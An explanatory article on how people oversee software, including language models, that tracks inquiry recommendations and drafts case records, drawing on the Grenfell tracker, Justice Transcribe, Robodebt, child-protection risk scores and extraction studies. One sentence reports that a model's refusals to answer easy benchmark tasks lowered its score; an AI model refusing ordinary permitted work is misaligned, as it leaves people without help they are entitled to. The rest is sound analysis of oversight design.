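# Human oversight of automated planning and tracking systems: recommendation trackers and case records

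## What planning and tracking systems do, and where people come in

A planning and tracking system is software that records what an organisation should do, proposes or schedules the actions, and reports their progress. Governments use them to follow up public inquiries, hospitals to make sure patients come back for a second scan, and auditors to check a company's report against the rules it must meet. Most of this work is reading and writing documents, so organisations now give parts of it to language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Human oversight means all the arrangements by which people check, correct, stop and answer for such a system.

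A recommendation tracker follows a recommendation from its source document until someone declares it carried out. A case-documentation tool transcribes, summarises or drafts the official record of a person's case.

### Two tools in use

In June 2017 a fire in Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The public inquiry published its final report in September 2024. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) is a public dashboard that can be searched by recommendation, by "owner" (the body that has to act) or by the government's response. Suppose a tenant who uses a wheelchair wants to know whether her landlord must plan for her escape from a fire. The relevant entry is recommendation 60, in the section on vulnerable people in the government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026). It shows that the government has accepted the recommendation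 "in principle", that work is "in progress", and that the ministry's director of fire policy is responsible. It also shows that the government's own policy on evacuation plans differs from what the inquiry asked for, though the government says the aim is the same.

Probation officers supervise people who are serving sentences in the community or have left prison, and each meeting needs a written record. Justice Transcribe, a tool in the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, turns the recorded conversation into a transcript, a summary and a structured record. Social workers use similar tools. After a day with ten appointments, an officer in the pilot told the Ministry of Justice, "I walked out at 8pm with everything logged." Before the pilot, the notes would have taken up the next morning.

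The tool has since spread to more than 12,000 officers, who used it to summarise over 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026. The time it saves is less certain. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) gives a saving of about 200,000 hours for the first 1.2 million meetings, but the ministry assumed a saving of ten minutes per meeting and did not account for the quality of the summaries.

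### From source record to closure

Both kinds of tool follow roughly the same steps. They capture the source record, extract the items that matter, classify them, propose an action and an owner, update the status, draft a report, and close the item. The Geneva Academy's *National Recommendations Tracking Database* lists the functions of the United Nations tool of that name in nearly this order. Officials may well have filled in every field of recommendation 60 by hand, but those fields still show what software has to produce if it takes over the work.

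Capture turns the source record (the original document, recording or evidence) into text that software can process. The output might be a transcript of a probation meeting, or the text of an inquiry report with its references intact. Recommendation 60, for example, carries the inquiry's reference 33.22.E. At every later step, anyone who doubts an output can use that reference to find the original wording.

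Extraction picks the items out of the text. In radiology, the items are sentences within free prose that advise a further scan. According to *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* (2025), 19.9% of reports on average contain such advice, and radiology departments usually do not track it. An early system by Lau, Payne and colleagues, described in *Extraction and Analysis of Clinically Important Follow-up Recommendations* (2019), extracts the recommendation sentence, then the reason, the test and the time frame as separate fields. For recommendation 60, the fields would be who must act (the owner and manager of every high-rise residential building), what they must do (prepare a personal evacuation plan), for whom (residents who may be unable to get out unaided) and by what means (a legal duty).

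Classification labels items so that people can find and count them. In the simplest version, described in ReliefWeb's *Smarter, Faster, Better*, the UN's humanitarian information service automatically tags incoming documents by country, type of content and source. The Digital Government Hub's *AI Action Plan Database* (2025) covers a more ambitious case, in which AI extracted over 4,700 recommendations from 10,068 public submissions on US AI policy and tagged each one by topic, type of organisation and the agency meant to act on it. Recommendation 60 belongs to one of four themes, "Vulnerable people and Phase 1 recommendations". A case-documentation tool also classifies when it sorts what a person said under the headings of the record.

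The next output is a task with a responsible body and, often, a date. For recommendation 60, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government is responsible for two tasks: passing a law that extends fire risk assessments into residents' flats, with their agreement, and publishing a toolkit and guidance. Little of this is in the recommendation itself, so software that proposes these details also has to use the government's response, or they will be guesses.

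Status is usually a label from a short list. The UK government's *Fuller Inquiry Recommendations Dashboard* (2026), which follows up an inquiry into the abuse of bodies in hospital mortuaries, uses one list for the government's response (accepted in full, accepted in principle, under consideration) and another for delivery (not started, in progress, completed). A recommendation can therefore be marked "completed" even if the government accepted it only in principle.

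A status can also record whether a text meets a requirement. *SARA* (Hillebrand, de Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that auditors at PwC Germany, an accounting firm, use to check a company's sustainability report against whichever of the EU's roughly 1,700 reporting requirements apply. For each requirement, SARA proposes the passages that address it and a verdict of fulfilled, partially fulfilled or not fulfilled. Clients typically send back three to six revised versions. Each time, SARA carries over the auditor's earlier decisions and marks a match as pending if the client has changed or deleted the passage.

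A draft report may be just a count. The summary page of the same *Progress report September 2026* gives 61 Grenfell recommendations, 31 in progress and 30 complete. A draft may also be several pages of prose. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (Decostanzi, Mejova and Kalimeri, 2025) describes a system that groups humanitarian documents by subject, generates questions about them, answers the questions with citations and adds an executive summary.

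Closure is the formal decision that a recommendation needs no further action. At this step, the system proposes changing the status to "complete", ideally with the evidence attached. The UK government's published completion test for recommendation 60 requires both the new law and the toolkit with its guidance. Even with such a test, a recommendation can be marked complete before every condition is met. The government's September 2026 update on the construction industry lists recommendation 3 as complete and "fully discharged", although one of the recommendation's three listed conditions, a transfer of budgets, is still "expected in autumn 2026".

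### Rules, classifiers and language models

Three kinds of software do this work, often inside one product. Rule-based software follows instructions that a person wrote, such as sending a reminder when a deadline passes or copying any paragraph that begins with a certain phrase. (Programmers write such text patterns as "regular expressions".) The software always gives the same output for the same input, and when it goes wrong, someone can find the faulty rule. But it misses any recommendation worded in a way that the rule's author did not foresee.

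A trained classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled and assigns new items to the same categories. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses one to sort bills, speeches and news into themes such as health or economics. Two groups of staff must first validate the list of themes, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Thematic classification of portal content* (2024). In *Machine learning*, HURIDOCS, which builds databases for human rights groups, describes a variant that suggests labels and improves as users add their own. The organisation has also applied machine learning to UPR Info's collection of UN recommendations. Because a classifier only chooses among existing categories, it can put a text under the wrong theme but cannot invent a theme or a sentence.

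A language model takes instructions in ordinary prose and produces text. Because it needs no labelled examples of the particular task, it can do some of the work that classifiers used to do. SARA, for example, uses a language model where an earlier tool from the same line of research used a trained classifier. However, a language model's output can contain anything, including statements with no basis in the source.

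The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, is a fair example of how these systems mix language models with older methods. Of the ten AI uses it listed as of March 2026, eight involve a language model, usually alongside an older method. For example, GAO finds laws that require it to carry out an audit by combining regular expressions, a comparison of texts by meaning, and a language model. The use closest to a recommendation tracker was still an early prototype. It matches GAO's recommendations to the legislation that followed from them.

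The usual division of labour in 2026 looks roughly like this:

| Step | Software that typically does it |
|---|---|
| Capture | Speech recognition or page-reading models; rules for dates and reference numbers |
| Extract | Language models; rules where the wording is fixed |
| Classify | Trained classifiers or language models, within categories that people set |
| Propose an action and an owner | Language models for the action; rules for routing it to an owner |
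| Update the status | Rules for deadlines; language models for comparing a text with a requirement |
| Draft a report | Language models for prose; rules for counts |
| Close | Rules for missing fields; language models for comparing evidence with the completion test |

### Three arrangements of human involvement

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. In this account, people can intervene only if they understand enough to see that something needs doing and have enough control to do it. Organisations usually have a person either approve each output, monitor the system and step in when needed, or set the rules and review overall results.

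Recommendation 60 shows the difference. If the ministry published the toolkit and the guidance, tracking software could find both and mark the recommendation "complete". That status would be wrong, because the completion test also requires a law, which the government has promised only for "when Parliamentary time allows".

If a person must approve each output, the new status waits in a queue. A reviewer, the person who checks an automated output and can change or reject it, compares the status with the completion test. The reviewer sees that Parliament has passed no such law and rejects the change, so the public entry stays the same. However, somebody has to read every proposal for all 61 recommendations.

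When a person's role is to monitor the software and step in if needed, the software changes the public entry at once and logs the change, perhaps with an alert. An official who notices the change can reverse it. Until then, the tenant in the wheelchair reads that the matter is complete, and how long she is misled depends on how often the official checks.

If a person sets the rules, nobody looks at this particular change. A senior official decides in advance what the software may do by itself, and every few months she reviews the totals and a sample of entries. A rule that software may never close a recommendation that depends on legislation would have prevented the error. Without that rule, the total of completed recommendations rises from 30 to 31, and she will discover the error only if recommendation 60 is in her sample.

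Practitioners often call approval "human in the loop" and monitoring "human on the loop". Approval is common where an output affects a particular person or a formal finding. PwC's auditors confirm or reject each passage that SARA proposes. When people on probation check in online, software compares their video with a photograph on file, and a probation practitioner verifies the result. In another Ministry of Justice scheme, software matches the movements of people with GPS tags against the places of recorded crimes, and staff review the matches before they prepare evidence for the police. One government had all AI outputs from its public consultation on AI checked against the original submissions, according to the OECD's catalogue of such projects. Staff at Brazil's Chamber of Deputies have a role closer to rule-setting, since they approve the themes and the website then builds its thematic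 pages automatically.

The arrangements can also coexist. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or halts single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone watches many outputs and redesigns or retrains the system. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Approval and monitoring are both real-time oversight, while rule-setting is mostly systemic. In their hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong finding for one patient, a clinical safety officer looks for patterns across patients, and a committee restricts the tool to certain patient groups. One person may hold several of these roles.

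### Terms for errors and for measuring them

Fabrication, which many people call hallucination, is content in an AI output that has no basis in the source record. A progress report stating that Parliament had already passed the law for recommendation 60 would contain one. An omission is something relevant that the output leaves out, such as the fact that an assessment inside a flat needs the resident's agreement. A careful reader may suspect a fabrication from the output alone, but finding an omission usually means going back to the source.

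Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the system did not flag. For example, a reviewer might approve a recommendation as "complete" even though the same screen shows that it has not met the completion test. A reviewer might also check every recommendation on the software's list without asking whether any are missing.

Sensitivity and precision are two measures of how well the system and its reviewers perform. Suppose an inquiry report contains 50 recommendations, and the software flags 60 passages, 45 of which are recommendations. Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of true cases that the software finds, in this example 45 out of 50, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, in this example 45 out of 60, or 75%.

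Raising sensitivity usually lowers precision, and which matters more depends on the consequences of a mistake. Hillebrand and colleagues favour sensitivity, arguing that an auditor can easily dismiss an irrelevant passage but is worse off when the software misses a relevant one. They tested SARA, using OpenAI's gpt-5.4, on two company reports with 874 annotated requirements. It matched passages to requirements with an average sensitivity of 70.6% and an average precision of 48.6%. They did not measure the accuracy of SARA's verdicts because they had no expert verdicts for comparison.

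The override rate is the share of automated outputs that reviewers change or reject. If reviewers reject nine of the 60 flagged passages, all of them rightly, the override rate is 15%. But 15 of the software's 60 flags (25%) were false, so six wrong passages still go through as recommendations. The override rate also excludes the five recommendations that the software never flagged.

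## Deciding which judgements to leave to people

Software can get a status or a case note wrong for different reasons, and a better model removes only some of them. An organisation deciding which steps need a person should first ask why each step would fail, and then how often.

### Four causes of failure

Often the record does not contain the fact that matters. An audio recording of a probation meeting includes what the man on probation said, but not the bruise on his cheek or what his sister told the officer by phone the day before. A model could only guess at either from the audio. Sometimes the missing fact is in another record, and wider access solves the problem. Tracking software that can search Parliament's website, for instance, can find out whether the law needed for recommendation 60 has passed. A good model may also flag that something is missing and request it. But a person still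 has to find out any fact that has not been written down.

Other mistakes come from categories that are open to interpretation. The government has promised the law for recommendation 60 "when Parliamentary time allows", and two officials could read every document and still disagree about whether that counts as "in progress". A better model can apply one interpretation consistently and identify borderline entries, but choosing the interpretation remains a policy decision however good the model is.

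An official who sees only a model's consistent answers can miss that people waver on the same question. In one of the tests in *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people answered reworded questions about values consistently about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models did so every time. The test used survey answers, not case decisions.

The software can also perform unevenly, handling one case correctly and then failing on a repeat of it or on a case that differs only trivially. Better models reduce this cause more than any other, but they have not removed it.

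Finally, some decisions need a person who has the authority to make them and can give reasons, and the law sometimes requires one. A model can often write good reasons, but someone who loses a benefit also needs to know who made the decision and who can change it if the reasons are wrong. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, studied a Dutch city where caseworkers use Avola, software that applies the written rules on welfare eligibility. Legal experts validate the rules, and caseworkers make the final decision. Even so, when city staff, ombudsmen and civil society groups mapped the whole arrangement, the hazards they identified included wrongful decisions that people could not contest. More accurate software would make wrongful decisions rarer, but it would not give people a way to challenge the ones that remain.

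### How uneven current models are

In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues gave 18 models 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. The tasks come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each model attempted every task six times.

The usual measure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Kelly and colleagues also estimated the chance that a model gets all four tasks in a family right four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model succeeds on *c* of its six attempts at a task, the chance that four attempts picked at random are all correct is C(*c*,4)/C(6,4), where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts out of *n*. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four tasks. A model that fails one of its six attempts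 at one task, and none at the other three, scores only 5/15, or 33%, for that family.

GPT-6.2 Astra, the best-performing model, succeeded on 97.8% of single attempts and scored 92.4% on the stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 91.2% of single attempts and scored 63.0% on the stricter measure, where its refusals to answer lowered its score by about four points. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from tasks a model always failed and half from tasks it sometimes got right.

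Newer versions do much better. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the stricter measure, and its successor scored nine points higher. Claude Fable improved from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. Images remain harder than text. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning did little to reduce them. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. This is a reason to check a tracker's figures more closely when they come from scanned pages and charts than when they come from clean text.

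Having a second model check the first probably helps less than you would expect from their separate error rates, because models tend to fail on the same tasks. At least two models failed in 122 of the families, and in 83 of those a single task accounted for at least half of the failed attempts. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant.

These rates do not apply directly to trackers or case files. Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one model had failed in an earlier panel, and the models had no search or other tools. But small error rates add up when a system repeats a step many times. Suppose software assigns the right status 97.8% of the time and its errors are independent. It would have about a one in four chance of getting all 61 Grenfell recommendations right. If it updated every entry monthly, it would make about 16 errors a year.

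### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme removed people from a step that depended on a fact missing from the record. According to the overview of the Royal Commission's *Report* (2023), reprinted in the *Tasmanian Times*, the Department of Human Services compared the income people had declared while on benefit with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the system, which needed no AI, divided the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole financial year.

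For example, a woman earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefit. She truthfully declares no income for those fortnights. The tax record shows only A$26,000 for the year. Averaging divides this by 26 and assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefit, and the system raises a debt against her.

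The size of the debt depends on the benefit rules. Suppose, for simplicity, that her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. The false overpayment is then A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, and the scheme's 10% penalty brings it to A$6,435. Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she claimed no benefit then, so this does not reduce her debt.

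The annual total was correct, but it did not show when she earned the money, and Australian law based benefits on actual income in each fortnight. Uneven earnings were common among casual workers. Austaxpolicy, a tax policy blog, cites official figures for 2014 in which about 53% of them had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

The department had been comparing these two sets of figures for years. Before Robodebt, a mismatch only prompted an officer to review the file, and officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year. The officer contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more specific payment records. Under Robodebt, the person had to disprove the figure, sometimes for work done five years earlier. Officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In the 2015 pilots,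 only about 40% of people made contact.

The first online version of the scheme involved "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them, according to the report, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023). By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A statement by the prime minister, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives a higher count of more than 500,000 victims. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

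The Commission concluded that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and falsely said that the method of assessing income would not change. Later, members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because an average could not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging in the others. In 2018, outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was not permissible, but nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it. The government did not stop relying on averages alone until November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had reached the same conclusion and while it was settling a court case over the practice.

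The Commission described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. It also criticised ministers for defending the scheme after its faults became apparent, and found that the watchdogs had done nothing to hinder it. It referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, whose *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them, both officials. One had intentionally misled another department while the Cabinet proposal was being prepared, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who had approved the proposal's development. They referred nobody for prosecution because key parts of the evidence were inadmissible in court.

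Having a person in every case would not necessarily have prevented the harm, although the Royal Commission called "removing the human element" a key factor, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. The department also ran a manual version in 2015, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's figure if nobody replied. Staff who followed that procedure carefully would have approved the same false debts. The older system gave people some protection because an officer obtained the missing payment records and could then decide that there was no debt.

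A current language model could do some of that fetching. It could write to employers, read payslips and explain the letter to the person who received it, which might well have prevented many of the false debts. But it could not have made averaging lawful. Allens Hub (2023), a technology law centre, told the Commission that effective access to a human arbiter was missing, and a model would not have supplied that either. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, an explanation in plain language, and publication of the rules so that independent experts can examine them.

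### Risk scores in child protection

Some child protection agencies in the United States instead leave the decision with staff and give them a computer-generated risk score as one more piece of evidence. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which of 207 reports of maltreatment to investigate. Teams could see the risk score for a random subset of the reports. The score ranged from 1 to 20 and used 460 items of historical data to predict how likely the child was to enter care within two years. Teams discussed each case before looking at any score.

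Caseworkers ignored scores in the middle of the range. One said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me. I don't know what that means." They paid more attention to very high and very low scores, but mainly as confirmation. The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its own view. When a score conflicted with their view, caseworkers usually explained it away. Only two decisions changed, after scores of 16 and 20, and the scores had no significant association with the decisions to investigate.

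Most of the caseworkers' explanations were about missing context. The score did not use the new report, so it could not reflect an injury described there or a recent divorce that had set off a parent's drinking. It also left out how trustworthy the person making the report was, whether the family was already getting help, which adults the child stayed with, and what behaviour is normal at a given age. In one case, caseworkers thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying overnight with a new step-parent.

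These explanations may have been right, but the study did not test them. The caseworkers had little training in how the score worked, and some wrongly assumed that it included parents' criminal records. The transcripts also come from one county, soon after it began using the tool, which was a statistical model that could not read text. A language model could read the new report and perhaps identify the injury and the divorce, but it could not take into account this neighbour's three false reports unless someone had recorded that they were false.

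An older case tests more directly whether staff notice a wrong score. In 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania introduced a similar tool for staff who screen calls about children, and later discovered that a technical fault had given it some wrong inputs. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared how staff responded to correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow the incorrect ones, even when going against the tool required a supervisor's approval. Many of the errors were small, and nobody had told the staff about the fault, but they had other information about the family, which is probably how they could tell that a score was wrong.

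### The case for less human involvement

The judgements left to people may still be unreliable, as they have been in grading, where *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of evidence. In 1912 and 1913, teachers who marked identical exams gave marks dozens of points apart. More recently, 28 graders of computing work showed near-zero agreement despite sharing a marking scheme, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In one set of British clinical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one result in 25 from pass to fail or the reverse. Grading is different from casework, but an auditor who decides whether a requirement is "partially fulfilled" makes a quite similar judgement.

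People also make simple mistakes. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, individuals working without tools got 90.8% of the original tasks right, seven points below GPT-6.2 Astra's score on the originals and variants together.

Review also takes time. The Douglas County teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. If probation officers spent five minutes checking each of the 1.5 million meeting summaries that Justice Transcribe has produced, they would need 125,000 hours and lose half of the ten minutes that the ministry assumes the tool saves per meeting. At 20,000 files a year, Australia's compliance officers would have needed 43 years to review the 866,857 mismatches initially targeted by Robodebt. People may go without money or help while they wait for a decision. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* lists accuracy and consistency, as well as efficiency, among the potential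 benefits of automation. An engineer can also correct a systematic software mistake for everyone at once, which is not possible with mistakes made by 12,000 probation officers.

Adding a reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose software gets 95 of 100 cases right. A reviewer corrects two of the five errors but also overturns four correct answers, so the total drops to 93. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

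This argument seems right for some steps in tracking and casework. The losses in the meta-analysis were in tasks where people made decisions, and they occurred when the AI alone was better than the person alone. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and models have improved a lot since then, so the software now outperforms people more often. If an organisation has measured its software against its staff on, say, sorting documents by theme, and the software is more accurate, letting staff change individual labels will probably make the labels less accurate. Their time is better spent finding patterns in the errors.

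The argument is weaker when the person can find out something that the software cannot. In a typical experiment of this kind, both judge the same fixed case, whereas a compliance officer can ring an employer for more information. The meta-analysis also found gains where people alone did better than the AI, and smaller risks in creating content than in making decisions. The second finding is mildly encouraging for officers who edit a draft record. The meta-analysis has little bearing on decisions that somebody must be able to explain and reverse, because accuracy is only part of what those decisions require.

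Clearing a backlog is not always worth much, which also weakens the argument from backlogs. The 20,000 files that Australian officers reviewed each year had the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. The Commission thought these files had probably yielded most of the money already.

Later results from child protection are more favourable to combining risk scores with staff judgement. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) report a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. With the score, more of the children at the highest predicted risk received services or went into foster care, little changed for the others, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. The researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.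 Rittenhouse (2026) found that when staff used the Allegheny tool, the gap between Black and White children narrowed in both investigations and removals from home.

This is consistent with the meta-analysis, because both county studies show what a score adds to human decisions, not how the score would have done by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it. That comparison is more useful to an agency that has other reasons to keep a person in charge of removing children from their homes. It is less clear why scores changed decisions in Northampton County but hardly any in Douglas County. One possible reason is that the Douglas County teams had already settled on a decision in discussion before they saw the score.

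### Sorting the steps

An organisation can ask four questions about each step of its system. They are a rule of thumb that follows from the causes above, and they may not settle every case.

1. Does the step depend on a fact that the software cannot get? If so, a person finds out the fact before the output takes effect.
2. Can someone undo a wrong output before anybody relies on it? A correction in the database is not enough if other people have already copied the mistake or acted on it.
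3. How much harm would a wrong output do, and to whom?
4. Could someone reasonably demand reasons for the result, or want to challenge it? If so, a named person who has the power to decide otherwise makes the decision, and the software only prepares it.

If neither the first nor the last question shows that a person is needed, the level of oversight depends on harm and reversibility. A person approves each output that could do serious harm and is hard to undo. If only one of these is true, monitoring is usually enough. For the rest, a person sets the rules and checks a sample. Where categories are open to interpretation, an official first writes down which reading applies, with examples, and the software refers whatever does not fit to a person.

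The table applies this to the tracker entry for recommendation 60 and to the record of a probation meeting.

| Step | Fact missing? | Easy to undo? | Harm if wrong | Reasons needed? | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker: assign a theme | No | Yes | Small | No | Person sets the rules |
| Tracker: change "not started" to "in progress" | Rarely | Yes | Moderate | Rarely | Person monitors |
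| Tracker: name the body that must act | Sometimes | Only until work starts | Moderate | Sometimes | Person approves |
| Tracker: close the recommendation | Often | No, once attention has moved on | Serious | Yes | Person decides |
| Case record: book the next appointment | Rarely | Yes | Small, if the officer sees the booking | No | Person monitors |
| Case record: summarise the meeting | Often | No, once others have copied it | Serious | Sometimes | Person approves |
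| Case record: treat a missed appointment as a breach | Often | No | Serious | Yes | Person decides |

Some of these answers depend on details of the system. Booking an appointment is harmless only if the officer sees the booking. If the software sends the letter itself and the man has moved house, he may miss a meeting he never heard about. The row for "in progress" assumes that an official has already decided whether a promise to legislate counts.

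The judgements that need a person also change as software gains access to more records. If a tracker can read Parliament's website, nobody has to look up whether a law has passed, although an official still decides whether to close the recommendation. Missed appointments are harder to automate. Software can count the absences and draft the breach notice, but someone may have missed an appointment because he was in hospital with his daughter, and the officer will often have to ring him to find that out.

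## Checking the recommendations that software finds and sorts

A wrong theme is easy to correct once someone notices it, but a reviewer who checks only the tracker's entries will not learn about a recommendation that the software overlooked, because it has no entry.

### From a sentence to a database entry

Software first has to decide which sentences contain a recommendation. A trained classifier can score each sentence separately. The one in *Identifying Imaging Follow-Up in Radiology Reports* reached an F1 score of 0.87. F1 is 2PS/(P + S), where P is precision and S is sensitivity, and it is high only if both are high. Another option is to give a language model the whole report and instruct it to list every recommendation and its details.

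The next field is the topic. The Danish Institute for Human Rights' *Methodology* describes an algorithm that has sorted about 200,000 UN recommendations and observations by the targets of the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development agenda for 2030. An expert first picked out examples for each target, using phrases such as "trafficking of women" for the target on violence against women, and built a dictionary of typical terms, each with a weight. The algorithm uses the examples and the dictionary to calculate how likely a new text is to match each target. It leaves a recommendation unclassified if it fits no target. The institute wanted the algorithm to replace human classification entirely.

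Action types are harder, because they depend on small differences in wording. UPR Info is a Geneva organisation that follows the UN's Universal Periodic Review (UPR), in which states examine each other's human rights records about every five years and recommend changes. UPR Info's *Action category* (2016) ranks each recommendation from 1 to 5, mainly by its first verb. In *Framing the Picture*, McMahon, the political scientist who developed the scale, gives the share of recommendations at each rank.

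| Rank | What the recommendation asks for | Typical verbs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Action by other states, a request for technical help, or sharing information | call on, seek, share | under 1% |
| 2 | Continuing existing efforts | continue, maintain | 16% |
| 3 | Considering a change | consider, examine, review | 8% |
| 4 | General action | promote, strengthen, take steps towards | 39% |
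| 5 | Specific action | ratify, abolish, investigate | 36% |

The addressee is whoever has to act on the recommendation. For the UPR, software can enter the country under review as the default addressee, but this is wrong for the few recommendations at rank 1 that address other states.

### Wording that software gets wrong

Advice often depends on a condition. In *Automated Identification of Incidentalomas Requiring Follow-Up*, Park, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could pick out unexpected findings that needed another look in 80 radiology reports. One report read "tiny sub-6 mm lung nodule, follow-up if high risk". The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave too much weight to the reassuring words and labelled the nodule as needing no follow-up. The report alone may not show whether the patient needs follow-up, because her risk depends on facts such as whether she smokes. Software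 should copy the condition into a separate field, and a person should then check whether it applies.

GPT-OSS-20B missed 5 of the 29 findings that needed follow-up, and GPT-4o missed 7 or 10, depending on the instructions. In the answer key, the annotators had wrongly marked four findings as new, although words such as "stable" showed that radiologists already knew about them. The model was right to leave these out. Overall, the model agreed with the key about as well as the two medical residents who annotated the reports agreed with each other.

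Older classifiers also missed abbreviations such as "f/u CT advised" and mishandled standard sentences that the reporting software inserts, such as "follow-up per Fleischner Society guidelines". The language models usually linked these standard sentences to the right finding.

When a passage recommends several actions, the software has to create a separate task for each, with its own date. "MRI brain in two weeks, repeat bloods in 3 mos," for example, needs two tasks. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (Laufer, Aperstein and Apartsin, 2026) tested this on synthetic notes with up to two actions each. GPT-4o-mini and a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B nearly always named the right action, with F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99. Their scores fell to between 0.51 and 0.57 when the date also had to be right. A reviewer who checked only the names of the tests would have missed the date errors.

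Laufer and colleagues' own system scored about 0.99 on the same measure. It uses a small trained model to link each action to its time phrase, and ordinary code to count the days from the visit date. The two language models are small and old, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the notes, so current models may well do much better on real notes. Calculating dates in ordinary code is still a good idea because it takes little computing power and, when a date is wrong, someone can see whether the software picked the wrong phrase or miscounted.

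A recommendation that contains two actions causes a different problem if it can have only one label. When the actions are equally important, UPR Info generally ranks the recommendation by the first. For example, "ratify the Convention against Torture and consider abolishing the death penalty" would be ranked 5, for "ratify". This loses little information in statistics, but in a tracker the single entry might read "complete" once the state ratifies the convention, even if it never considers abolition. Splitting the recommendation into two entries with the same reference number avoids this.

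Software can misrank a recommendation if it looks only at the first verb. It would assign rank 2 to "continue and strengthen", but under UPR Info's rules the second verb decides, so the correct rank is 4. "Improve women's rights by amending the family code" begins with a general verb but belongs at rank 5 because it names a specific action. A programmer can add these rules to the software or to a language model's instructions. Even with these rules, two careful people could rank "Take steps towards ratifying the convention" differently, because it contains a phrase from rank 4 and a verb from rank 5.

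Such errors matter when people draw conclusions from the totals. According to McMahon, states accepted 55% of recommendations at ranks 3 and 5, and 88% of those at the other ranks. If software regularly put general recommendations at rank 5, states would appear more willing to accept specific commitments than they are.

Some recommendations are worded so vaguely that a correct label is of little use. UPR Info's *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) describes civil servants who do not know how to carry out recommendations to "improve the human rights situation in your country". A model asked to propose a task will probably produce a sensible one, such as a national action plan, but the recommending state did not ask for it. Software should mark such an entry as having no specific action and leave officials to decide what to do.

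The addressee may also be missing, as in one radiology report's recommendation to "Consider dedicated CT abdomen pelvis for further characterization". The doctor who ordered the original scan is usually responsible, so software can fill in that name, but the patient may have changed doctors since. Recommendation 60 of the Grenfell inquiry names building owners and managers, but the ministry has to act first. A reviewer therefore needs to know whether the software found the addressee in the text or inferred it.

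Some mistakes are already in the captured text before software finds or sorts the recommendations. UN Human Rights Analytics' *Every recommendation the UN has ever made on human rights* (2026) is a cleaned version of a UN index with 267,537 records. The project edited the text of about 21% of them, often to remove web formatting or repair words that page-reading software had garbled. Another 3,294 records had a broken label for the type of text, and 108 were missing their country. When several labels from one document look wrong, it is worth checking the text before the classifier.

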